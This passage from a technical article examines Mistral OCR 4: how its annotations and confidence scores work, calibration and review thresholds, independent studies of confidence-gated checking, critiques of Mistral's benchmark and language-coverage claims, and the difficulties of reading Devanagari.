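For the invoice, the schema might include fields for an invoice number, a date and an amount due. OCR 4 reads the page, then Mistral passes the OCR output and the schema to mistral-small-2603, which writes the JSON. This is a general-purpose model released in March 2026 as Mistral Small 4. The customer can add instructions in a prompt, for example to give all dates in one format.

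Mistral AI's guide to annotations now describes one method for all file types, in which the second model receives the Markdown and the first eight image regions that the OCR model extracted. For PDFs in Mistral's earlier annotations, the second model worked from images of the pages and did not see the OCR output.

The change makes the Markdown and the JSON less likely to give different totals, but customers can no longer spot errors by comparing two separate readings. If OCR 4 moves the 450.00 credit into the "Charge" column, the second model now receives a table with that error, and a field for total charges will contain 1,650.00. A customer who wants an independent reading has to arrange it separately.

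If the customer supplies a schema for images, Mistral still makes a separate model call for each one, so a report with 25 charts needs 25 calls on top of the OCR and the document-level call. One request can include both image and document schemas. The document-level call still receives only the first eight images, so the image schema is the place to request a number that appears only in the twentieth chart.

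Mistral's *Extract Data from Documents via Annotations*, a tutorial with working code, gives an example of such a schema. The schema has fields for each image's description and type, which must be "graph", "text", "table" or "image". The types "text" and "table" could help catch the failure that Reducto reported in the first model, where part of a page came back as a picture with no transcription. The tutorial still limits document annotation to eight pages, although Mistral removed that restriction in January, so customers who copy the code will process only the start of a longer file.

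Document AI's JSON contains the fields the customer defined, without coordinates. To show an employee where the amount due came from, the program also has to request blocks and search them for "750.00". It may find the number in more than one block, or in none if the second model has rewritten it as "750".

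## Confidence scores and human checking

Mistral recommends OCR 4's confidence scores for "efficient use of human verifiers", meaning software accepts high-scoring text and sends the rest to a person.

Customers request the scores with the confidence_scores_granularity parameter. The "page" setting returns the average and lowest score for each page, and "word" adds a score for every word. On 16 July 2026, the day it released OCR 4.1, Mistral AI added a "block" setting, which returns the average and lowest score for each block's content and a score for its label. A redaction program could use the label score to send blocks with low scores to a person, in case the model has labeled a signature as an image. One request returns either block scores or word scores, so a customer who wants both has to send the document twice or calculate the block scores from the word scores.

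A page's average confidence score reveals little about single errors. If 299 words on a page score 0.998 and a misread total scores 0.30, the average is still 0.996. The lowest score on the page would reveal the misread total, but a long page nearly always has a low score somewhere, so a rule based on the lowest score may send almost every page to a person. *Confidence scores*, part of the documentation for another document converter, Docling, describes a compromise of reporting the 5th percentile alongside the mean. The 5th percentile reveals a badly read region but may miss a single misread word.

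### From token probabilities to a score

Before writing each token, a vision-language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the image and the text so far. If a digit is smudged, the model might give "200" a probability of 0.80 and "700" most of the rest. The probability of the chosen token can serve as a confidence score.

Many words and numbers consist of several tokens, so the software has to combine their probabilities. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) gives the simplest method, which is to multiply them:

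P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

If the model writes "4,200" as three tokens, "4", a comma and "200", with probabilities of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.80, the product is 0.79, the lowest value is 0.80 and the mean is 0.93. The mean partly masks the low probability of the last token. The product shrinks as the text gets longer, and for 500 tokens with a probability of 0.999 each, it is 0.61.

Another option is entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the alternatives. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) looks for entropy peaks in a transcription, because a blurred superscript or a half-hidden minus sign may have caused them.

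Mistral does not explain how it calculates confidence scores in the launch post, the API documentation, the changelog or the OCR 4.1 model card. Token probabilities are the obvious candidate because the model computes them anyway, but Mistral could have trained a separate component to predict errors. The sample response in the documentation doesn't show which method it uses. The sample's page minimum, 0.9823, matches the lowest word score, but its page average, 0.9946, is lower than the average of the listed word scores, 0.9964. Mistral may average over tokens instead of words, or someone may have typed the sample by hand.

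### Calibration

A score of 0.95 is only useful as a probability if about 95% of the words with that score are correct. Calibration is how well scores match the real share of correct readings. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE, which *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) defines by sorting the results into bands by score and comparing each band's average score with its accuracy:

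ECE = Σ (words in band / all words) × |share correct in band − average score in band|

Suppose a company processes 100 pages of 300 words each, then checks every word by hand. These numbers are invented:

| Score | Words | Average score | Wrong words | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1 | 27,000 | 0.998 | 108 | 99.6% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 2,100 | 0.975 | 84 | 96.0% |
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 600 | 0.90 | 108 | 82.0% |
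| Below 0.80 | 300 | 0.60 | 150 | 50.0% |

The ECE is 0.90 × 0.002 + 0.07 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.08 + 0.01 × 0.10, or about 0.005. Despite this low average, the top band contains twice as many errors as its scores imply (108 instead of 54), and nobody would check the words in that band.

A model can also have a low ECE without its scores being useful. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model can appear well calibrated by giving every answer the same score, equal to its average accuracy. In the example, scoring every word 0.985 would give an ECE of zero, but the scores would not help anyone find an error.

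A second measure, AUROC, covers this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Near-constant scores do occur in practice. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about pictures with an average confidence of 0.999, and only 55.6% of the answers were right. (The paper notes that the short answers may partly explain this, and the task was not OCR.)

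Mistral gives no ECE, AUROC or other calibration data for OCR 4 or OCR 4.1 in the four documents listed above. Customers therefore cannot tell from them whether 1%, 5% or 15% of words with a score of 0.95 are wrong.

### Choosing a threshold

The company can use the same invented batch to work out what would have happened at different thresholds. The table assumes that a person reads every word scored below the threshold and corrects every error among them.

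| Threshold | Words to check | Errors caught | Errors missed | Error rate in accepted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 300 | 150 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 900 | 258 | 192 | 0.7% |
| 0.99 | 3,000 | 342 | 108 | 0.4% |

At five seconds per word, checking takes 75 minutes at a threshold of 0.95 and more than four hours at 0.99. The extra checking catches 84 more errors, or one for every 25 additional words. Even at 0.99, slightly more than one error per page gets through.

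A confidence threshold that suits one set of pages may not suit another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold on one sample and testing it once on another, then reporting the share of results the system accepts and the errors that remain. A company should repeat the test when the model changes. Customers who used the alias mistral-ocr-latest moved from OCR 4 to OCR 4.1 after just over three weeks, and the two models' scores may not mean the same thing.

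The example also leaves out errors that word scores can miss. If the model skips a table row, the missing words have no scores. If it moves the 450.00 toner credit into the "Charge" column, it may still score the digits close to 1 because it read them correctly. When a customer uses Document AI, a second model fills in the fields. Mistral's documentation describes scores for pages, blocks and words, but none for those fields, so a correctly read total could end up in the wrong field without any warning.

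### How well scores find errors

The closest published test of this kind of checking comes from Bangladesh, where operators digitize handwritten land registers by typing them. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (2026), Munim, Ahmed and colleagues describe their employer's small model, which drafts the records for people to check. A page gets a quick check if the lowest token probability in every field is at least 0.99, and a full field-by-field review otherwise.

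The rule was tested on 5,122 index pages, which list record and plot numbers, from villages that were not in the training data. It passed 2,702 pages for a quick check, of which 19 contained an error, and sent 97.2% of the pages with errors to full review. In a separate timing study, four operators worked about three times faster with the drafts than by typing, and their accuracy did not fall.

The rule passed 17% of the pages in one village and 88% in another, and in five of the 15 villages, fewer than 99% of the passed pages were correct. The 0.99 threshold may look slightly better than it is, because the team picked it after seeing some of the test villages. When they chose a threshold on other villages to reach 99% accuracy, it reached 98.7% on the test pages. Owners' names and addresses, which run to about 150 characters, met the 0.99 threshold on only 0.6% of the pages that had them,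 so a person had to review nearly all of them in full.

Token probabilities did much worse in a test on business invoices. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) had GPT-4o extract fields and used the mean log-probability of each field's tokens as its confidence score. These scores had an AUROC of 0.705 and an ECE of 0.245. Kumar, who works at a software vendor, argues that the probabilities measure the model's uncertainty about the text it writes, while many errors come from bad scans or confusing layouts. A model that copies noise from a scan can give the wrong text a high probability.

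In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC tried a simpler method. They asked two models to state their confidence in each field of invoices and advertising order forms. The stated scores were unreliable. Asking the same question five times and counting the matching answers didn't help, because the models often repeated the same wrong value.

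The table compares the signals in the three studies.

| Study | Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Munim and colleagues, index pages | First token's probability | 0.53 |
| | Mean token probability | 0.93 |
| | Lowest token probability | 0.95 |
| | Product of token probabilities | 0.95 |
| Kumar, invoices | Mean log-probability | 0.71 |
| | Classifier trained on several token statistics | 0.88 |
| | Classifier that also uses OCR, image and layout checks | 0.93 |
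| Jin and colleagues, invoices and forms | Confidence stated by the model | 0.55 to 0.74 |
| | Combined outside checks | 0.91 to 0.99 |

How the software combines the probabilities matters. In Kumar's test, a classifier that used the lowest value, the spread and other token statistics was far better than the mean alone. The first token's probability was almost useless on the Bengali pages, because any digit of a plot number can be wrong. Munim and colleagues note that another study, *ConfBench*, found it more useful than the mean, perhaps because the start of an ordinary word largely determines the rest.

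Training probably also matters. The Bengali model had learned from about 41,000 index pages of the same kind, while GPT-4o had no special training for the invoices. Mistral built OCR 4 for documents in general rather than one customer's forms, so neither result predicts how well its confidence scores would perform.

A company can repair poor calibration more easily than poor ranking. Kumar's combined score had an ECE of 0.199, and adjusting it to match the accuracy observed on a separate sample brought this down to 0.034. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.928 to 0.926. With a few hundred hand-checked fields, a customer could make a similar adjustment to Mistral's scores, but it would not help if wrong words score as high as correct ones. (Kumar's test had only 267 fields, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

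Outside checks can add information that the model's own scores lack. Jin and colleagues compared each value with the text from a separate OCR engine, checked whether it was in the usual place for that field, tested whether net plus tax equaled gross, and asked a second model. When errors were limited to 10% of the accepted fields, their system could approve 49% to 72% of fields automatically, compared with 0.1% to 7.0% using the models' own signals. That error rate would still be far too high for paying invoices.

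### Invented text in the Uruguayan archive

An invented word still gets a confidence score, so a threshold could catch it. Gardella and colleagues' study of Uruguayan dictatorship documents shows why this would be valuable. The pages come from an archive of more than three million, mostly typewritten reports by government agencies. All thirteen vision-language models had a median character error rate of 6.2% or less. Yet models still invented names and words, even though those that accepted free-form instructions were told not to invent missing text.

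Gardella and colleagues counted text as a hallucination if it was plausible but unsupported or contradicted by the image. They described examples but did not count the hallucinations, so the study shows that low error rates and invented text can occur together, but not how often. They also did not measure confidence, so the study does not show whether it would flag the invented text.

Confidence scores may catch some types of invented text better than others. The models disagreed about how to read an unreadable smudge, which suggests that the image didn't support any one of their readings over the others, so token probabilities would probably be low there. But most of the swapped names and countries occurred where the text was clearly legible, and there the models' knowledge of language seems to have overridden the image. The wrong name could then have a high probability, and a reviewer who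 checked only low-scoring words would miss it.

Comparing the outputs of several models is another way to catch such errors. *Consensus Entropy* (2025) uses disagreement between vision-language models as a warning sign and reports an AUROC of 0.92. Running several models takes more computing, and the comparison misses errors that the models share.

A spelling checker helps less than it did with older engines. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) found that the wrong letters of a general-purpose vision-language model formed real words far more often than chance, while those of an older type of system mostly did not. Any confidence score is also limited because it estimates how likely an error is, not how much harm it would do. In the paper's examples, a reader easily repairs "strategicallv" but cannot tell that the agency "ACFD" should be "AGFD". A company could therefore set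 a stricter threshold for names, amounts and account numbers than for body text.

### Recommended and excluded uses

Mistral recommends OCR 4 for agents that fill in forms, process invoices and run compliance checks, "especially in legal, financial services, and healthcare". In the same post, it rules out medical diagnosis, legal advice or judgment, high-stakes financial decisions and safety-critical systems, because the model is "not a decision-maker".

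The two lists are compatible if the software reads and a person decides. OCR 4 can transcribe a lab report for a doctor who makes the diagnosis, or extract the income from a payslip for a loan officer who approves or refuses the loan. "Compliance checks" are harder to classify. A program that tells an employee a contract has no signature block is reporting what it read, but one that blocks a payment for that reason has made the decision.

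The person who makes the decision may still have the wrong facts. If OCR 4 misreads a dose and gives it a score of 0.998, nobody checks the dose, and the doctor receives it as part of the record. According to ConductAtlas, which analyzes companies' terms, Mistral tells customers in its contract to "always verify the reliability, accuracy, and completeness of the Output" before relying on it. Taken literally, this includes the high-scoring text that the scores are meant to let people skip.

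The Bengali system's review process is safer for high-stakes work. A person reviews every record and a second person approves it, so the confidence scores only determine how closely the first person looks. With OCR 4, a company could do something similar by showing a reviewer each value that a decision depends on, next to its block on the scan, whatever its confidence score.

Quick checks still rely on people paying attention. In the Bengali test, only about one in 142 quick-check pages contained an error, and reviewers could confirm a page with one key press. Munim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers begin to approve drafts without reading them as time passes. They suggest auditing quick-checked pages in each new village and using a stricter threshold there at first.

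## Mistral's accuracy claims at launch

Mistral supported its accuracy claims for OCR 4 with three main results. In blind comparisons, people preferred OCR 4's output to rival systems' 72% of the time on average. The model also scored 85.20 on olmOCR-bench and 93.07 on OmniDocBench, the two public benchmarks on which outsiders had already tested OCR 3. Mistral also reported a score of 0.98 on a private multilingual test. Mistral organized or ran all of these tests itself.

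### The 72% preference study

For the blind comparisons, Mistral chose more than 600 documents in at least 12 languages, supplied by outside vendors, to reflect real use in industry. Independent annotators ranked OCR 4's output against a rival's without knowing which system had produced which. OCR 4 won on most documents against each rival.

This is stronger evidence than the 74% win rate Mistral had claimed for OCR 3 over OCR 2, because that time it did not disclose who or what had judged the outputs. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If annotators compared OCR 4 with a given rival on 600 documents, the 95% margin of error for a win rate of 72% is 3.6 percentage points:

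1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 600) = 0.036

If Mistral divided the documents equally among 12 languages, each language had about 50, and the margin of error for one language is 12 points. The study is therefore too small to compare systems in a single language unless one system is far ahead.

The 72% win rate is an average over rivals, so it depends on which rivals Mistral included. For example, OCR 4 would average 72% if it won 60% of its comparisons with four strong systems and 84% of those with four weak ones. A customer choosing between OCR 4 and one of the strong systems would need the 60% figure.

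Mistral does not explain how it counted ties, which can make a large difference. For the first olmOCR model, Poznanski and colleagues showed judges 2,000 pairs of outputs. The judges expressed a preference in only 452 cases. They skipped the other 1,548 pairs as too similar or marked them as invalid. Suppose a system won 72% of the 452 judgments, or about 325. If the other pairs were all ties and each counted as half a win, the win rate would be only 55%:

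(325 + 1,548 / 2) / 2,000 = 0.55

Mistral's annotators preferred OCR 4 on a majority of documents, so its study either had far fewer ties, left them out, or did not allow them.

Mistral also did not publish the documents, the outputs or the annotators' instructions with the result, so nobody else can repeat the study. The Decoder's *Mistral's new OCR model beats competitors in 72 percent of blind test* rightly attributes the 72 percent figure to the company. The instructions matter because they define what "better" means. Poznanski and colleagues told their judges to consider reading order, completeness and structure. Without such guidance, an annotator might prefer the output with the neater table and miss a wrong digit in it.

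Mistral argues that human judgments avoid much of the "annotation and formatting noise" in automated scores. People don't mark a correct reading as wrong because of a typo in a reference file, but they do react to formatting. Like the win rate for OCR 3, the figure doesn't show how many errors the model made.

### How olmOCR-bench works

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the nonprofit that developed olmOCR, built olmOCR-bench from 1,403 PDF pages and 7,010 pass-or-fail tests. Its data card, Allen Institute for AI's *olmOCR-bench*, divides them into seven categories:

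| Category | Pages | Tests | What the tests check |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv math | 522 | 2,927 | Formulas in research papers |
| Old scans with math | 36 | 458 | Formulas in scanned books |
| Tables | 188 | 1,020 | Whether cells have the right neighbors |
| Multiple columns | 231 | 884 | Whether one passage comes before another |
| Headers and footers | 266 | 753 | Whether the output leaves them out |
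| Old scans | 98 | 526 | Whether certain text is present, absent or in order |
| Long tiny text | 62 | 442 | Whether passages of small print are present |

An eighth category, "base", checks that the output contains no long repetitions or characters from the wrong language.

In the invoice example, a table test could check that "Credit" is above 450.00 and fail an output that moved the amount to the "Charge" column. For formulas, the software draws the output with KaTeX, a program that displays LaTeX, and compares the positions of the symbols. *olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) argues that such tests are fairer than counting character changes. For example, a caption can come before or after the paragraph beside it. Counting character changes would penalize one of these positions, while a test of whether the paragraph stays in one piece accepts both.

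The overall score is the average of the eight category scores, not the share of all tests passed. Math from arXiv makes up 42% of the tests but only an eighth of the score, so failing a small-print test lowers the score nearly seven times as much as failing an arXiv math test. Almost every modern system scores above 90 in the base category, which raises their overall scores.

LlamaIndex, whose parser competes with Mistral's, criticizes the benchmark's choice of documents. According to its *OlmOCR-Bench Review*, about 56% of the underlying collection is academic, and the benchmark excludes fillable forms, languages other than English, and any tables that Google's Gemini Flash could not parse consistently. The score of 85.20 is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on invoices and forms, two of the main document types Mistral recommends the model for.

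OCR 4's score of 85.2 suggests progress between versions. Ai2 measured 72.0 for Mistral's first OCR model, and *Falcon Perception* reported 81.7 for OCR 3. Different groups ran these tests, so the 3.5-point gain from OCR 3 to OCR 4 is approximate.

### Models that had already scored higher

Mistral says in the body of the post that OCR 4 has the top olmOCR-bench score "amongst the models we tested". In the highlights at the top, it leaves out this condition and calls 85.20 "the top overall score". At least three models had higher published scores before 23 June:

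| Model | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Parser2-Pro | 87.6 | 11 May 2026 |
| Infinity-Parser2-Flash | 86.0 | 11 May 2026 |
| Chandra OCR 2 | 85.9 | 16 March 2026 |
| Mistral OCR 4 | 85.20 | 23 June 2026 |

The Infinity-Parser2 scores come from *Infinity-Parser2-Pro*, the model page of the developer, infly. The description of an early software package, *Infinity-Parser2*, had already given 86.7 for the Pro model. Datalab's *Chandra OCR 2* gives the 85.9 score, and CodeSOTA's *Chandra 2* gives its date. The model's file page, Datalab's *chandra-ocr-2*, records a later correction to 85.8.

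Mistral may have relied on the score table that Ai2 publishes with the benchmark's code. That table lists neither Infinity-Parser2 nor Chandra OCR 2, and its highest score is 83.1, for the first Chandra. But the newer results were not obscure. In a launch-day discussion on Hacker News, one commenter described using Infinity-Parser2-Flash and consulting olmOCR-bench the day before to find the best tool.

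Ai2 gives margins of error of about one point for most scores, so OCR 4, Chandra OCR 2 and Infinity-Parser2-Flash are too close to rank. Infinity-Parser2-Pro's 2.4-point lead is harder to attribute to chance. All four scores come from the models' own developers.

A higher score may partly reflect training for this kind of test. Poznanski and colleagues generated 30,381 similar tests from synthetic pages and rewarded olmOCR 2 for passing them. This training, together with averaging the weights of six trained copies, raised its score from 78.5 to 82.4. A model trained this way also learns the benchmark's conventions, such as leaving out page headers, even though some customers want to keep them.

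Mistral ran the rival systems itself, and settings can greatly affect a score. Poznanski and colleagues raised the first olmOCR model's score from 68.2 to 75.8 without retraining the model. They gained 4.6 points by starting with less randomness in the choice of words and increasing it only when the model got stuck, and another 3 points by correcting the order of text and image in the prompt. A similar error in Mistral's setup for one rival could have changed the ranking, and outsiders cannot check for one without the settings and outputs.

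### How OmniDocBench scores a page

Unlike olmOCR-bench, OmniDocBench gives partial credit. Ouyang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *OmniDocBench*, introduced it with 981 pages from nine kinds of document, including textbooks, financial reports, exam papers and newspapers. Version 1.5 has 1,355 pages and averages three scores:

Overall = [100 × (1 − text edit distance) + TEDS + CDM] / 3

The text edit distance works like the character error rate but divides by the length of the longer text, so it never exceeds 1. Reading "Total: 4,200 EUR" as "Total: 4,700 EUR" gives a distance of 1/16, or 0.0625, and a text score of 93.75.

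TEDS, or tree-edit-distance-based similarity, scores tables. The software represents each table as a tree, in which the table branches into rows and the rows into cells, and finds the cheapest way to turn one tree into the other. Adding or removing a row or cell costs 1. Changing the text in a cell costs between 0 and 1, depending on how much of it differs. *ICDAR 2021 Competition on Scientific Literature Parsing* (2021) gives the formula:

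TEDS = 1 − (cost of the changes) / (number of nodes in the larger tree)

The small invoice table has 13 nodes: the table itself, three rows and nine cells. If a parser drops the empty cell before the 450.00 credit, TEDS is 1 − 1/13, or 92.3 on a scale of 100. TEDS therefore reflects an error that doesn't affect the character error rate. It is less sensitive to a wrong digit. Reading 1,200.00 as 1,700.00 changes one of eight characters in one cell, and TEDS is still 99.0. Errors also lower the score less in larger tables. In a three-column table with a header and 60 more rows, dropping a cell lowers TEDS by about 0.4 points.

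CDM, or character detection matching, scores formulas. *Image Over Text* (2024), which introduced it, explains the steps. The software draws the predicted and the reference formula, giving each symbol its own color so that it can find the symbol's position. It pairs the symbols in the two images, then discards pairs where the symbols differ or their relative positions are inconsistent. The score combines the matches (TP), the extra symbols in the output (FP) and the symbols it lacks (FN):

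CDM = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

The formula (x+y)+z=x+(y+z) has 15 symbols. If a parser reads one z as a 2, then 14 symbols match, the 2 is extra and one z is missing. The CDM score is 28/30, or 93.3%.

An output with the wrong total, the missing table cell and the misread z would score:

(93.75 + 92.3 + 93.3) / 3 = 93.1

This is almost exactly OCR 4's score, although the output overstates a total by 500 euros, puts a credit in the wrong column and changes a variable. These examples are very short, so each mistake lowers the score a lot. On full pages, OCR 4 must have read far more text correctly to reach 93.07. But readers cannot tell from the score whether its remaining errors are harmless differences in notation or wrong amounts.

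Mistral gives only the total score in the text of its post. Separate scores for text, tables and formulas would show where the model is weak and let readers check the total. For example, *OmniDocBench*, a table from Nanonets, which also sells OCR models, gives the company's own Nanonets OCR2+ model an overall score of 89.5. Applying the scoring formula to the listed component scores gives 87.9.

Mistral also doesn't name the version of OmniDocBench it used. The original version reported its overall result as an edit distance, where lower is better, so OCR 4's score of 93.07 probably comes from version 1.5 or 1.6. The version affects OCR 4's rank. On version 1.5, 93.07 would be slightly above the 92.86 that CodeSOTA listed for PaddleOCR-VL. On version 1.6, it would be below the scores infly lists for the newer PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 (94.87) and Infinity-Parser2-Pro (93.95). By contrast, *Infinity-Parser2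 Technical Report* (2026) uses three versions and specifies which one each test used, and *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba, names version 1.6 in its abstract.

Mistral did not claim first place on OmniDocBench, but OCR 4's score there is far above the 79.75 and 85.20 that outside groups had measured for OCR 3. (OCR 4's olmOCR-bench score also happens to be 85.20.) Some of the improvement could come from differences in versions, pages and settings.

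### Five ways to lose points for a correct answer

Mistral examined the mismatches behind its scores and concluded that most were not errors by the model. It blamed the way the benchmarks compare outputs and described five recurring problems:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong reference | The reference misspells a cited author's name, and the model copies the correct spelling from the page |
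| Equivalent LaTeX | The model writes "(x+y)" and the reference has "\left(x+y\right)", which looks the same on the page |
| Split equation | The model writes a+b=c as two fragments, "a+b" and "=c" |
| Column order | A word continues in the next column, as in "certifi-cates", and the test treats the correct text as out of order |
| Headers and footers | The page's title has the same wording as its header, and the test requires that wording to be absent |

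The first problem is plausible on both benchmarks because models helped create the reference data. Ai2 used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce the tests for tables and small print, although people then checked every test by hand. Ouyang and colleagues had models draft the annotations for OmniDocBench and people correct them. The benchmark's maintainers later fixed typos that those checks had missed in some of the text and table annotations.

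Mistral's complaint about equivalent LaTeX is weaker. It blames a "string comparison", but both benchmarks compare formulas after rendering them. *Image Over Text* shows why this is necessary with an example like the one in the table. The correct formula has a plain edit distance of 0.571 from its reference, while CDM treats the two ways of writing the brackets as a match.

*Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* (2025) found that CDM cannot process Unicode symbols written in place of LaTeX commands, and that in rare cases it fails to recognize equivalent symbols. OmniDocBench scores formulas within a sentence as ordinary text, so differences in notation can lower their scores.

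Split equations are a more convincing problem. olmOCR-bench looks for a whole equation, so it finds no match when the model splits one in two. OmniDocBench extracts displayed equations separately from the text, so its formula score can fall if the model writes one as fragments within a sentence, even though a reader sees the same symbols. Whether this is a real error depends on the use. A student reading the page would not care, but a program that collects equations would get incomplete ones.

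Column order should affect OmniDocBench's overall score less, because the formula leaves out the separate reading-order score. olmOCR-bench does test order, but it allows approximate matches, so a stray hyphen should not always cause a failure.

The header problem is small and affects only olmOCR-bench, since OmniDocBench ignores headers and footers. Mistral's first OCR model scored 93.6 in olmOCR-bench's header and footer category. If OCR 4 did as well, fixing every failure in that category would add only 0.8 points to its overall score.

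Mistral's claim that most mismatches were not model errors is more plausible when measured by failed tests than by points lost. OCR 3 passed 48.8% of the tests on old scans. If OCR 4 did about the same, that category alone would account for 6.4 of the 14.8 points it lost. Mistral says the scoring problems are concentrated in mathematical, scientific and multi-column documents, so they probably explain few of the failures on old scans. But that pass rate would mean only about 270 failed tests on old scans, while failing 15% of the arXiv formulas would mean about 440.

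Mistral also claims that the problems "more often penalize correct output than reward incorrect output". The audit it describes cannot establish this, because it covered only mismatches and so missed any wrong output that passed a test. To compare the two kinds of mistake, Mistral would also have had to check a sample of the tests that OCR 4 passed.

There is good evidence that both benchmarks sometimes reward wrong output. *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* found that some formulas with misplaced superscripts or subscripts received perfect CDM scores. LlamaIndex points out that a model can drop whole paragraphs and still pass an olmOCR-bench test if its output contains the one phrase the test checks for. Neither source counts how often this happens, so it is unclear which kind of mistake is more common.

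Even if the benchmarks mostly penalize correct output, rivals lose points for the same reasons. A misspelled name in the reference text counts against every system that reads the page correctly. OCR 4 could therefore be more accurate than its 85.20 score reflects without being any better relative to its competitors.

They do not affect all rivals equally. A model trained on Gemini's output may repeat Gemini's mistakes and gain points where a reference contains the same mistakes. Conventions about headers can matter even more. In Ai2's tests, Nanonets-OCR2-3B scored 32.1 on headers and footers and 69.5 overall. With 95 in that category, its overall score would have been about 77. Mistral removed headers and footers from OCR 4's output before scoring, but does not say whether it did the same for rivals. If it did not, part of OCR 4's lead over some of them could come from this step.

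### The charts and the missing rivals

Several Hacker News commenters objected to the launch charts because their vertical axes did not start at zero. One noted that axes started at 50 and 95. On an axis that starts at 95, the bar for a score of 98 is three times as tall as the bar for 96. One reason to enlarge such differences is that a system that gets 98% right makes half as many errors as one that gets 96% right, but a chart of error rates with an axis starting at zero would show this without exaggeration.

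Other commenters asked about competitors missing from the comparisons, which included models from OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic's Claude, Google's Vision OCR service, or the specialist vendors Reducto, Pulse and Extend. Reducto's absence is notable because the company had published the most damaging early test of Mistral's first OCR model. Leaving out a strong rival can affect both the average win rate and the claim to first place.

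One commenter was reluctant to test OCR 4 because earlier versions had done well on Mistral's internal benchmarks but then performed worse than most competitors. The commenter linked to OmniAI's test of the first model and accused Mistral of using the public benchmarks' limitations as an excuse to promote internal results. The accusation is only partly fair, since Mistral included its score on olmOCR-bench, a public benchmark, in the highlights.

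Mistral calls the benchmarks "directional" and recommends that customers test OCR 4 on their own documents. LlamaIndex gives similar advice and suggests that 5 to 20 documents can be enough for a useful first test. A sample of that size can reveal a serious fault, such as a parser that returns tables as pictures, but it is too small to show which of two good systems is better. With 20 documents, a win rate of 72% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A company that mainly needs invoice totals can count the errors in a larger sample. If OCR 4 reads 300 totals without a mistake, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate on similar invoices is below 1%.

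## Coverage of 170 languages

Mistral AI says in its launch post, *Mistral OCR 4*, that the model supports 170 languages in 10 groups. As evidence, it cites an internal test called Crawl Multilingual, on which OCR 4 scored 0.98, with results for eight language groups. If both counts use the same grouping, two groups have no score. One outside test of Mistral's OCR covers 29 languages, but it predates OCR 4.

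### Which languages?

The text of the launch post does not name the 170 languages or give a score for any single one. Microsoft Azure repeats the figure in its catalogue, also without a list. Mistral links to a list of supported languages in its API documentation, but in December 2026 the company was still claiming strong performance in "more than 40 languages" in the sentence with the link, its figure from 2025. That sentence may be left over from older models, or both numbers may be right if OCR 4 produces some text in 170 languages and good text in about 40. A company with Khmer or Amharic documents cannot tell which explanation is correct.

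In the launch-day Hacker News discussion, *Mistral OCR 4*, one commenter asked for a complete list of supported languages and for benchmarks by language.

Mistral had published more detail about its first OCR model. In March 2025 it gave separate accuracy figures for 11 languages, ranging from 97.00% to 99.54%, according to Campus Technology's *Mistral AI Introduces AI-Powered OCR* (2025). It also claimed that the model could read "thousands of scripts, fonts, and languages". Unicode encodes only 172 scripts, so most of those thousands would have to be fonts and languages.

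The difference between a script and a language also matters for the newer claim, because a model that reads only Latin, Cyrillic and Arabic letters well can still cover a long list of languages. Hundreds of languages use the Latin alphabet. Adding Georgian or Kannada is harder because each has its own letters.

### Twelve languages in one average

One of the eight groups in Crawl Multilingual contains 12 languages, including Hindi, Japanese, Georgian and Kannada. On launch day Mistral called this group "rare" languages, which another Hacker News commenter found odd. Hindi has more than 300 million native speakers and Japanese about 120 million. Later copies of the post use the label "specialized languages", which is not a standard category either. The four languages use four different writing systems, so a model's success with one is weak evidence that it can read the others.

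An average over such a group can hide a complete failure. Suppose the group scored 0.95 (an invented figure), with each language counting equally. Eleven languages could be at 0.99 and the twelfth at 0.51:

(11 × 0.99 + 0.51) / 12 = 0.95

It gets worse if the average is over pages and some languages have many more of them. With 450 pages each of Hindi and Japanese at 0.99, and 10 pages of each of the other ten languages at 0.60, the average is again 0.95:

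0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.95

*GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) shows that an OCR system's accuracy can differ greatly between scripts. It tested 14 systems, none of them Mistral's, on short texts in 158 scripts, and counted a text as read if at most 5% of its characters were wrong. By this standard, one system read about 98% of the Japanese samples and almost none of the Georgian ones.

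Even a score for one script would not show how well the model reads every language that uses it. Most systems in that test did well on the Latin alphabet overall but scored much lower on a few languages. One cause is rare letters such as the Icelandic þ, which models confuse with p.

### Why Devanagari is hard to read

Devanagari is the script of Hindi, Marathi and Nepali, and the usual script for printing Sanskrit. A horizontal line along the top joins the letters of a word, so software cannot separate them by looking for gaps.

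In Devanagari, two consonants with no vowel between them often merge into a single shape called a conjunct. For example, क (ka) and ष (ṣa) become क्ष (kṣa), which resembles neither of them. A model therefore has to learn many more shapes than the basic alphabet contains.

Vowels that follow a consonant appear as signs around it. The sign is above the letter in के (ke), below it in कु (ku), to its right in की (kī) and to its left in कि (ki). In the last case, the sign comes before the consonant on the page but after it in speech and in the stored text. A dot under a letter, the nukta, can turn it into a different consonant.

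Numbers are another difficulty because Hindi documents use two sets of digits. An invoice may print the same amount as 4,200 or ४,२००. If the model converts one form into the other, the amount is still right, but a search for the printed form will miss it. Arabic has the same problem, and Alsubhi and colleagues found that a page could score nearly perfectly even with Eastern Arabic digits rewritten in Western form.

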